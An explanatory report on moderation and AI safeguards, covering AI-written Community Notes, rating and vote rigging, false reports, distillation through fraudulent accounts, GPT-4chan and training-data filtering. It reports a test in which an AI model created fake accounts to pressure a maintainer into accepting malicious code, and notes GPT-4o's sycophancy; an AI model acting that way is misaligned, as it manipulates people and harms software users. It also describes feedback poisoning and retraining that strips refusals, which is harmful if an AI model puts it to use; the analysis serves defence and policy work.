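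X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes", which it revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions produced by early May. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged a draft's main claim. Even so, X showed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. Each accepted revision also counts as a new note, which presumably means more ratings are needed.

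### Can raters keep up?

Miller and colleagues argue that X's own AI writer saves raters time rather than overloading them, even though writing is much faster than checking, as it is on Wikipedia. In June 2026, its notes made up 41% of those proposed and 52% of those shown, but received only 22% of all ratings. By these figures, other writers needed nearly four times as many ratings for each note shown. The R Street Institute found a similar gap in its earlier data, with 304 ratings per AI note shown and 908 per human note shown.

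X's AI writer uses fewer ratings partly by deleting some notes early. It checks the ratings on its notes every minute and can delete a note that has at least three ratings and seems unlikely to succeed. It also uses software to reject weak drafts before anyone sees them. In June it made about 240,000 drafts, and raters found about 3,600 of the resulting notes helpful.

These figures do more to ease fears of a flood of AI-written notes than concerns about the shortage of ratings. X says that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, so raters are getting more done. But most notes remain undecided, and human writers may be losing a reason to take part. Laprevotte cites research showing that people whose first note is shown are far more likely to write another.

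Of the posts with a shown note in June, 42% had no human-written proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write their own. Another possibility is that some would have written one if an AI had not already done so. A trial that excluded AI writers from a random selection of posts could separate these explanations.

### Who writes the notes

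X increasingly writes notes itself. In September 2026, its six AI accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes shown. Community Notes was supposed to move decisions about misinformation from the company to users, and DiResta argues that X has now taken back much of that power.

Miller and colleagues reply that X's writer has public code, uses the same public interface as outside developers, faces the same quotas and depends on the same raters. DiResta agrees that the raters are still a check, but notes that outsiders have to pay for Grok or for automated access to posts on X, which the company's engineers get for free. By her figures, raters find about 9% of the notes from X's accounts helpful, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers. X's dominance therefore probably owes more to the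 number of notes it writes than to their quality. X has gained influence over which corrections people get to consider and how they are worded, but it can't use those accounts to approve a note.

### Silence on divisive subjects

A rule that requires raters to agree works worst on the most divisive topics. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked for notes on posts that made false claims about the vote. It found that 93.1% of the posts had no note and only 13 carried a correction, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

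A post can appear without a note even when notes have been proposed for it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claim relied on screenshots of the Associated Press's figures changing as it updated them. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. People and AI writers both proposed notes, but none were shown.

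Defenders usually argue that agreement makes the published notes credible. Someone who distrusts journalists and officials may accept a correction that people on their own side have approved, and might stop trusting the system if it published notes that only their opponents liked. DiResta has supported the idea since 2022 for this reason. ISD similarly found, from more than a year of data, that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising subjects.

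This is a good reason not to lower the threshold for everything, but it doesn't justify relying on Community Notes alone. A false claim about how to vote does its damage before election day, whether or not the two camps ever agree about it. Platforms could keep professional fact-checkers for such cases, as TikTok has done alongside its own version of Community Notes.

### Agreement is not truth

The formula has no term for accuracy, so it can pass a note that repeats a mistake both camps share and reject a correct note that one camp dislikes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that coordinated raters can also keep a helpful note from appearing.

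The best evidence in the system's favour is a 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a relatively easy test, because raters can compare a note with a large body of published research. The study also predates AI note writers. The main 2026 studies of AI notes measured what raters thought of the notes rather than whether they were true.

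This gap matters more now that X trains a version of Grok on what raters have found helpful. OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic after the company gave users' thumbs-up ratings more weight in training. X's system has a safeguard those ratings lacked, because a note that appeals to only one camp scores badly. But it doesn't protect against a plausible error that both camps like, and a model trained on ratings could get better at producing such errors. Professional fact-checkers could test for this by checking a random sample of published notes every few months and comparing the error rates of human and AI writers.

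## How reports and ratings are manipulated

Reports, ratings and bans give some people a reason to cheat. A developer might report a rival's custom GPT because OpenAI can restrict where that GPT appears in the GPT Store. Someone who wants an audience might buy likes because, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI uses them in ranking content in its Explore feed. A banned user can open another account.

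Fake engagement is also cheap to buy. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* puts the price of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers, sold as a package, at about €1.41 on Bluesky and €12.08 on X. Five weeks after testers reported fake accounts, Facebook had removed 25% of them and TikTok about 7%.

Strangers can't send false reports about a private chat, but the user's own ratings of the answers can still harm the model if the provider trains on them.

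### False reports against an archive

On 15 February 2026, Meta suspended the main Facebook page of the July Revolutionary Alliance, a Bangladeshi group that collects videos of human rights abuses during the country's 2024 uprising. The page had about 547,000 followers. An account had threatened to take down the page unless the group deleted certain posts. Within two days, false copyright claims had targeted about seven posts, which Meta removed before suspending the page. Meta cited several copyright violations, but people named as claimants told the group they had never complained, according to Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026).

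This account comes mainly from the archivists, who don't claim to own all their footage, and it doesn't include Meta's explanation. Still, the threats and the claimants' denials make an honest copyright dispute unlikely. The same method works against people who check AI output. After similar claims, Facebook removed several reports by The Dissent, a Bangladeshi fact-checking site, including fact-checks of AI-generated images.

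Mass reporting is often hard to prove. Ethiopian creators have blamed it for sudden suspensions on TikTok. TikTok told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the evidence consisted of a few anecdotes, and that it reviews a video's content when it receives reports. If reviewers always judged the content correctly, the number of reports would affect only how soon they reviewed a video.

One defence is to penalise people who send false reports. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" ones. The same rule applies to complaints, which are appeals against a platform's decisions.

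Platforms seem to impose suspensions almost entirely for unfounded appeals. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. They reported 438 suspensions for unfounded notices and 1,654,304 for unfounded appeals, about 92% of them at YouTube. Suspensions for notices may be few because false notices are rare, because platforms seldom punish them, or because abusers use a fresh email address for each notice, so that no single sender appears to be a frequent offender.

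The penalty can also hurt the victims of false reports. The Bangladeshi group got its backup page restored only after several appeals. A platform that treated the early appeals as unfounded might have stopped reviewing the group's appeals before it discovered its mistake.

Meta could instead have checked the claimants' identities. That would have stopped some of the false claims, but it would also have delayed help for people with genuine complaints, including those who needed a harmful post removed quickly.

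### Fifty new accounts against three reliable reporters

Platforms can also give more weight to people whose past reports were correct. Suppose a forum's software hides a post after ten reports, until a moderator can read it. One person uses 50 new accounts to report a rival's accurate post, while three long-standing members report the invented story about the schoolteacher. The software hides the accurate post and leaves the invented story up.

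The forum could use this formula instead:

weight of a report = (1 + the sender's upheld reports) ÷ (50 + all the sender's decided reports)

A new account has a weight of 1 ÷ 50, or 0.02. If moderators have upheld 180 of a member's 200 earlier reports, that member has a weight of 181 ÷ 250, or about 0.72. The software now hides a post when the weights add up to at least 2.

| | Accurate post | Invented story |
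|---|---|---|
| Who reports it | 50 new accounts | 3 members with good records |
| Plain count | 50 | 3 |
| Result with a threshold of 10 reports | Hidden | Stays up |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Result with a threshold of 2 | Stays up | Hidden |

The weighted count gets both posts right, but it also discounts reports from honest newcomers. The software can't distinguish them from fake accounts, so it gives both a weight of 0.02. Hiding a post would therefore take 100 new accounts, whether fake or honest. Raising the starting weight to 0.05 would reduce that number to 40, but then the attack with 50 accounts would succeed.

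This matters because people harmed by a post are often reporting for the first time. The teacher may have joined the forum only to complain about the story. If she were the only person to report it, her report would have a hundredth of the weight needed to hide the story.

Newcomers can earn more influence by reporting accurately. After ten reports, nine of them upheld, a member's weight would be 0.17. An attacker with 50 such accounts would have a total weight of about 8, enough to hide almost anything. But building those records would take hundreds of accurate reports, which would help the forum.

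Account age is easier to fake. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that an operation mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes the operation was probably storing them for later use as "pre-aged inventory". A rule that made new accounts wait a month before reporting would delay the teacher but do little against someone with a stock of old accounts.

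Reporters' records also reflect moderators' mistakes. If moderators often misunderstand a dialect and reject valid reports about posts written in it, the people who sent those reports lose influence. A forum can limit the damage by having someone read every report and using weights to decide which posts to hide automatically and which to review first. Reports of immediate danger could go straight to a moderator, whoever sent them.

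### Raters who only appear to disagree

Community Notes requires a note to have support from raters with opposing viewpoints, but it infers those viewpoints from past ratings. Linked accounts can therefore rate earlier notes differently so that they look like opponents, then all approve the same note.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford University and X, simulated rating manipulation using X's public data. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores crossed the helpfulness threshold after fewer than ten ratings were added. The researchers estimated the cost at $30.50 per note, almost all of it for keeping ten phone-verified accounts for a month.

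The attack worked best on notes that were already fairly close to the threshold. So few ratings could not lift a note over the threshold if its score was low enough for X to label it "not helpful". The simulation also left out X's other protections and assumed that nobody else would rate the note. In practice, showing a note attracts more raters, who may vote it down again.

X has several defences against linked accounts, each with its own cost:

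| Defence | How it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings | X can discard their ratings | Honest people with the same interests may look linked |
| Checking the score against ratings that X requested | Attackers can't rely on X to ask their accounts | Volunteers who find notes themselves have less say |
| Waiting for more ratings | Honest raters have time to respond | Good notes appear later |

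Selvam and colleagues helped X introduce the second defence. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate a note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. This would raise the estimated cost to about $3,000, which is more likely to deter a prankster than a government.

X also has to look for suspicious rejections, because Selvam and colleagues found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. This can happen when most raters have similar views and someone with more extreme views on the same side rejects the note. The formula then attributes more of the note's support to viewpoint, but its estimate of the note's helpfulness can also rise.

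Stricter rules against manipulation slow publication and reduce coverage. Laprevotte's proposal for publishing more notes gives no influence to accounts without a rating record, though they could still affect X's existing formula. He also tested a safety margin that required a note to qualify even with one supporter removed. In a hypothetical worst case where new accounts had influence, the margin reduced the share of undecided notes that five new accounts could get published from 7.1% to 4.0%. But it also cut the number of extra notes by 45% and reduced the median time saved from nearly an hour to about ten minutes.

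In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, coordinated raters had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every helpful note with a particular political slant. An attacker needs far fewer people to affect a single note. Notes the coordinated raters didn't target were unaffected, so X could detect such a campaign by watching for a sudden fall in published notes from one political side.

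Model rankings can be manipulated too. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulations that dishonest voters could raise a chosen model's position. They could raise it further by also voting in contests between other models, so checking only the votes for the chosen model would miss part of the manipulation.

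### Dishonest feedback in training

The ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic may have been sincere. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of deliberately dishonest ratings. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, like any other user, but had no access to the training system.

The researchers trained a small open-weight model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. One goal was to make the model treat an invented animal called a "wag" as real. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a provider relying on that test would not have noticed the manipulation.

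The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With 200 dishonest ratings, it did not get the model to repeat the invented facts. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, only 16% of answers contained the false claim. The attack worked better on computer code. With 200 dishonest ratings, the model used an insecure way of connecting to a website in 60% of its open-ended answers. The model could already write such code, so the attack only had to make it do so more often.

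Adding more honest ratings did surprisingly little to protect the model. In a test with false financial news, 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. The researchers suggest this is because the dishonest ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

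These results come from small models without a commercial provider's safeguards, so they don't show that a few hundred users could do the same to ChatGPT. They do suggest that providers shouldn't rely on having many honest users for protection. Limiting each user's influence would help more. If a provider counted at most five ratings per account on any one subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100 dishonest ratings. But the same limit would discard most of the feedback from a doctor who corrected 100 medical answers.

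*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates how much damage an attacker could do by adapting to a model as it learns. It applies this analysis to a simple reward model trained on public helpfulness scores. A guarantee for that model wouldn't necessarily hold for a large chatbot. A model trained to respond less to dishonest ratings may also learn more slowly from honest ones.

Providers can also hold ratings back until staff have checked them for unusual patterns. This gives staff time to find linked accounts but delays the correction of real faults. OpenAI's risk assessments for ChatGPT's search service will have to consider manipulation, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large services to analyse how fake or automated use could affect the risks they pose.

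### A new account after a ban

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Fortune (2026) reported that the accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. That is an average of about 670 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

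Banning individual accounts did little to stop this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that the companies bought access through resellers, who replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accused.

The manipulator can also be an AI model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that, during a test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

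Anthropic has responded with classifiers and software that looks for suspicious behaviour across accounts. Resellers make this harder by mixing their clients' requests with those of unrelated customers, as SecurityBrief Asia reported. Closing every account in such a network may also cut off people who didn't know their access was unauthorised, but the other accounts can keep operating if Anthropic closes only the clearest cases.

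These methods also work better against large networks than against one person. Thousands of accounts may repeat the same requests or share payment details, but someone with a single new account leaves few patterns to find. OpenAI missed the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case. Requiring everyone to show identity documents would make it harder for banned users to return, but it would also exclude people without suitable documents and discourage those who need to ask a sensitive question anonymously.

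## Models whose weights anyone can download

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its weights, the numbers set during training, and can run the model on their own machine without further contact with the developer. Most of a provider's controls depend on that contact, so a banned user can run the downloaded model without opening a second account.

| Control | When a provider runs the model | When the user runs it |
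|---|---|---|
| Runtime filter | The provider can block an answer | The user can leave the filter out |
| Scanning | Software and reviewers can read conversations | Only the user sees them |
| User report | The provider can look up the conversation | The developer has no record to look up |
| Ban | The provider can close the account | There is no account to close |
| Referral | The provider can tell the police about a threat | The developer doesn't know about the threat |
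| Rollback | The provider can replace a faulty version for everyone | The old files keep working |

A developer can't roll back a model that people have already downloaded, which matters even when nobody means any harm. If OpenAI had published the weights of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it could have released a better version within days, but people who enjoyed the flattery could have kept using the old one.

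A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can again apply these controls, because it sees the traffic. A customer who objects to scanning can still run the same model on a private computer. That privacy benefits someone asking about an illness.

The remaining controls are less direct. The site that hosts the files can remove them, the developer can attach a licence, platforms can apply their rules to the outputs people post, and other professionals can condemn a release. If the man in the schoolteacher example had run a model on his laptop, the town forum would have been the first place where anyone else could act.

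### GPT-4chan

An early test of these controls came in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had further trained the open-source language model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. The public dataset he used contained more than 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*, a university teaching case.

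Kilcher named the model GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted on the same board without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, reports that the board's users were confused at first, but soon concluded from the pace of posting that they were dealing with a bot. On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the project. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, where visitors could download it or try it on a web page.

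Hugging Face restricted the model in stages. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first left the files available, provided that Kilcher warned people about the model and the online trial stayed off. One commenter in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that the user KCramer started on the model's page, objected that the files posed the greater risk. Flooding a forum requires generating posts automatically, which is much easier with the files than with a trial page.

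Fortune (2022) reported that the company hurriedly added an access gate on 7 June, after more than 1,000 downloads. It soon blocked downloads altogether, after more than 1,400. In a second discussion, *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher offered to accept warnings or registration. Staff eventually replied that they would block the model indefinitely because they had found no licence or gate that would limit its use to research. One of them added that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release and that it should have asked him to wait.

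Kilcher's main defence was that nobody had shown him a concrete harm from GPT-4chan that people couldn't already cause with older free models such as GPT-2. He also pointed out that he had not released the bots' code, and said that the board's users expected bots and foul language. He was probably right that the model didn't enable any entirely new kind of abuse. But a model that already writes hate speech saves an abuser work, as The Gradient argues. A lack of documented harm a few days after release is also weak evidence of safety.

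He also said that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The Gradient explains that this means little. The earlier models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions because they had learned the misconceptions. GPT-4chan also did worse than random guessing but was slightly closer to it, probably because the extra training had made it forget some of the misconceptions. Training GPT-J on random text might have raised its score even more.

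On 21 June the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated an open letter, which 360 people had signed by 5 July. Liang and Reich (2022) called Kilcher's use of the bots "a clear example of irresponsible practice" and acknowledged that AI researchers lacked shared norms for responsible release. They accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it. They did not ask anyone to withdraw the files.

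### What the response achieved

Kilcher revealed the experiment only after the bots had written all 30,000 posts, so the response could not prevent any of them. The response also came too late to contain the files, because other users had put copies on the Internet Archive and shared them as torrents. Hugging Face told Kilcher not to link to these copies and to remove the checksums that helped people verify them, but let him keep a link to a project website that explained how to get the model.

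A simple calculation shows why a few days made so much difference. If each of n downloads has an independent chance p of leading to a public copy, then

chance of at least one public copy = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one download in 1,000 leads to a public copy, the chance of at least one copy after 1,400 downloads is about 75%. Stopping at 1,000 downloads would have reduced that chance only to 63%. Limiting access to 50 researchers from the first day would have reduced it to about 5%.

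The block still stopped people who would have downloaded the model on a whim after watching the video. But Kilcher said that many researchers were also asking him to run tests they could no longer run themselves.

GPT-4chan had a lasting effect on Hugging Face's rules. According to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), the company had no content policy for such a case when Kilcher uploaded the model. It published one in August 2022 but left the standards for models open for public discussion. In June 2023 it applied a list of restricted content to models as well, and said it would consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

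### Licences and access gates

The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, let people use a model on the condition that they don't use it for listed purposes, such as trying to predict who will commit a crime. The share of model pages on Hugging Face with these licences rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% in January 2023.

Compliance with a licence is harder to measure than adoption because a developer can't see what someone does with a model on a private computer. If the developer discovers a breach, it has to identify the person and take legal action, and in the meantime the model files still work without a valid licence. Licences are therefore more useful against a company with customers and assets than against an anonymous harasser.

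An access gate makes a licence somewhat stronger by requiring people to explicitly accept the terms and give their contact details to the owner of the repository, the page that holds the files. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher who led the criticism of GPT-4chan, recommended following the practice used for sensitive medical data, where applicants describe their research and sign an agreement. But if the uploader decides who gets access, the gate does little when the uploader is the problem. It also can't stop an approved person from passing the files on.

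Hosting sites can enforce licences by removing models. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Gorwa and Veale object that such a clause can suppress legitimate satire. The company at first concealed who had requested the removal, then said it was the rights holder. It is still unclear whether officials applied pressure. A site may also enforce a broad clause selectively, as the headline of a 404 Media report suggests: *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*.

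### Reports and removals since 2025

Anyone can report a repository on Hugging Face by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describing the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion, where the developer can answer and outsiders can see how the site responds. This public process poorly serves a woman who has found a model that makes fake nudes of her, because her complaint may draw attention to the model. Reports about comments, by contrast, go to the moderation team.

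Hugging Face's content policy, dated April 2025, allows the company to remove content and to suspend or close accounts. People who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Under a clause ConductAtlas quotes, clear violations are "subject to immediate action". An older Hugging Face statement lists milder steps for high-risk models, such as making them less prominent, asking the owner to make them private or gating access to them.

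The best recent evidence on enforcement concerns image models. In May 2025 Civitai, another hosting site, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment companies, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users organised an archiving effort and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. The notice period was fair to uploaders but gave people time to make copies. When the news site Transformer asked about such models for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a Hugging Face spokeswoman said staff were always working to identify violations and encouraged people to report them.

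A year later, the non-profit AI Forensics examined Hugging Face's Spaces, small apps that people can use on the site without downloading anything. Its report, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), found signs of output checking in only 3% of the image-editing Spaces audited. Of the requests AI Forensics monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) reports that seven of the nine leading models made an AI-generated woman topless on request.

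The test was small, with nine models and one prompt, but the result is damaging because Spaces run online, so their operators could filter the outputs and Hugging Face could require them to. Open weights therefore don't explain the missing checks. In a letter to the company on 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked what review such tools had gone through before the public could use them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). An EU ban on "nudification" apps began to apply in December 2026, too late to affect these findings.

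Nobody knows how many harmful models the sites host. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) includes a search from May 2026 that found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face under terms such as "realistic", "young" and "undress". The figure isn't a count of abusive models, because many harmless models are described as "realistic" and a search by name misses harmful ones with innocent descriptions. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han and colleagues (2026) tested public image generators, found some that seemed benign until the researchers examined their outputs, and reported the high-risk cases to Hugging Face. A site that waits for user reports is likely to learn of such models late, if at all.

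### Are professional norms enough?

Some cases suggest that professional norms can prevent harmful releases. Before GPT-4chan, several research teams had trained models to generate hate speech so as to improve its detection, and The Gradient notes that none of the papers it lists involved releasing such a model. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, software that made fake nudes from photos of women, took it down after an outcry among programmers.

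DeepNude also shows that disapproval may not stop software from spreading. Other people reverse-engineered it and uploaded their own versions to the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub removed copies, but Gorwa and Veale found several online in autumn 2023. They also describe contributors to a face-swapping tool who protected their reputations by working under anonymous alternative accounts. Criticism may even reward someone who wants attention. Messages from Kilcher's online community suggest that he and his followers had partly expected the anger over GPT-4chan.

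Once a model is released, norms fail if even one person who has the files republishes them. Norms work best before release, on people who care what their colleagues think. GPT-4chan, DeepNude and the models that moved from Civitai support the claim that release is irreversible.

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, but it doesn't always do lasting harm. A downloaded copy doesn't improve on its own, so an old text generator becomes less attractive to abusers as better ones appear. A model that can imitate a particular woman's body or explain how to make a nerve agent may stay dangerous for much longer.

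The stakes are higher now than in 2022. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months, so a provider's scans and bans may only delay a determined attacker. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

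Resellers offer access to closed models, so keeping weights private would not have blocked every way for attackers to use a model. Martin gives no figures for how many attacks used open models or resold access. The NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Organisations can therefore reduce the harm even though nobody can recall the open models.

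Before publishing a model's weights, a company can offer the model only through its own service, where it can scan conversations, collect complaints and correct faults while a rollback is still possible. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which still has an effect after people download the model. Neither step would reliably have prevented GPT-4chan, because Kilcher started with a general-purpose model and added the hate speech himself.

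## How review after release compares with filtering before it

Pre-deployment filtering can stop a harmful answer from ever existing, while later review usually begins after someone has read it. A simple formula helps to show how much this difference matters:

harmful views = N × p × (1 − b) × (1 − r) × V × [1 − d × (1 − s)]

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of outputs | 1,000,000 |
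| p | Share that would be harmful without any safeguards | 0.001 |
| b | Share of those that measures before release prevent | 0.9 |
| r | Share of the rest that the runtime filter blocks | 0.8 |
| V | Average views of a harmful output if nobody removes it | 100 |
| d | Share of the shown harmful outputs that later review finds and removes | 0.5 |
| s | Share of an output's views that come before its removal | 0.6 |

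In an invented example, 1,000 of a model's million outputs would be harmful without safeguards. Measures taken before release reduce these to 100, and a runtime filter blocks 80 of those. The remaining 20 would get 2,000 views at 100 views each. Review after release finds ten of them, but only after each has had 60 views, so it prevents 400 views and reduces the total to 1,600.

The next table shows what happens if the provider halves one weakness at a time.

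| Improvement | Harmful views |
|---|---|
| None | 1,600 |
| Measures before release miss 5% instead of 10% | 800 |
| The runtime filter misses 10% instead of 20% | 800 |
| Later review misses 25% instead of 50% | 1,400 |
| Removal comes after 30% of views instead of 60% | 1,300 |

Better prevention does more in this example because blocking a harmful output prevents all of its views. Later review prevents only the views that would have come after removal, so even if it found every harmful output, 1,200 views would remain. Faster removal would reduce that number, but it is hard to achieve. In the research on Community Notes, about 80% of a post's engagement came before the note.

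The formula can overstate how well a set of safeguards works, because the harmful outputs that reach the runtime filter are the ones that refusal training failed to prevent, and these may be unusually hard to recognise. In the filter placement study by Hu and colleagues, the answer filter caught only about 35% of the harmful answers that trained models still gave. With r at 0.35 instead of 0.8, the example would end with 5,200 harmful views.

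Using an average for V, by contrast, can understate what later review achieves. Suppose one of the 20 outputs would get 1,810 views and the other 19 would get ten each, for the same total of 2,000. If readers report only the popular one, d is 5%. Removing it after 60% of its views still prevents 724 views, more than the 400 in the original example. Readers are most likely to report what many of them have seen, so platforms may do better than their recall suggests.

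The number of views is also a poor measure of harm for some kinds of output. Although an insult does more damage as more people read it, usable instructions for a biological weapon can cause serious harm even if only one person reads them.

### A private chat has one reader

In a private chat, V is 1 and the only view comes before any removal, so s is also 1. The term in square brackets then equals 1 for any d, and the 20 harmful answers in the example produce 20 harmful views even if reviewers later delete them all. Review can help only with future answers, by stopping the user or correcting the model.

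A ban is most useful when the user would otherwise have kept making requests. It might stop a scammer who generates new messages every day, but it does little to prevent harm by someone who needed only one set of instructions and already has it.

Correcting the model can do more. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 harmful answers a month and one fault causes a quarter of them. If complaints lead the provider to correct the fault after two months, the year's total falls from 240 to 190. Correcting it before release would have reduced the total to 180, so the late correction achieves five-sixths of the possible reduction. The same formula applies, with s as the share of harmful answers that come before the correction (two months out of 12) and d as the share caused by faults that review uncovers (a quarter).

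Correcting faults after release works well when they cause many small harms over a long period, but badly when most of the harm comes in the first few days or can come from a single answer.

### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it. Anyone who has the weights can undo refusal training with a little further training. Earlier methods meant to resist such retraining had consistently failed within several hundred updates of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would resist for longer if it had never been trained on the dangerous material.

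The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, filtered training documents in two stages. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. Software then searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could check the rest and keep the harmless ones.

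This arrangement takes little computing power because a quick check clears most of the material, as in OpenAI's two-stage scanning of conversations. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, including one on unfiltered data. For another, the "strong" filter removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8.4% of the main training set, without using the classifier. A "weak" version used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it kept nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged.

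The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology related to biological weapons. The test covers fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, although guessing among four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model is never shown the options side by side.

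On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but filtering was slightly less effective than circuit breaking, a later form of training that scrambles how a model processes harmful text. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge in the filtered models.

Filtering had a clearer advantage when the team tried to undo the protection. They retrained the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the other protections. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company could therefore accidentally remove a safeguard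 such as circuit breaking by adapting a model to its own documents.

### Where data filtering stops working

The retraining attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run many thousands. They think finding good training material would be harder. The public dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent might require rarer expertise. These obstacles would deter a lone amateur more than a well-funded group.

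Attackers can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. When the researchers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, so a filtered model that can search the web might still explain what it finds. Circuit breaking helped against this attack, but no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. If the passage is easy to find online, an attacker could have read it without the model.

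The team also added documents with deliberate errors about dangerous biology, to try to replace the models' real knowledge with false knowledge. This had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' test scores. The false documents may have taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. In other studies, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering can remove a precise scientific fact because few documents contain it, while a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on such precise knowledge.

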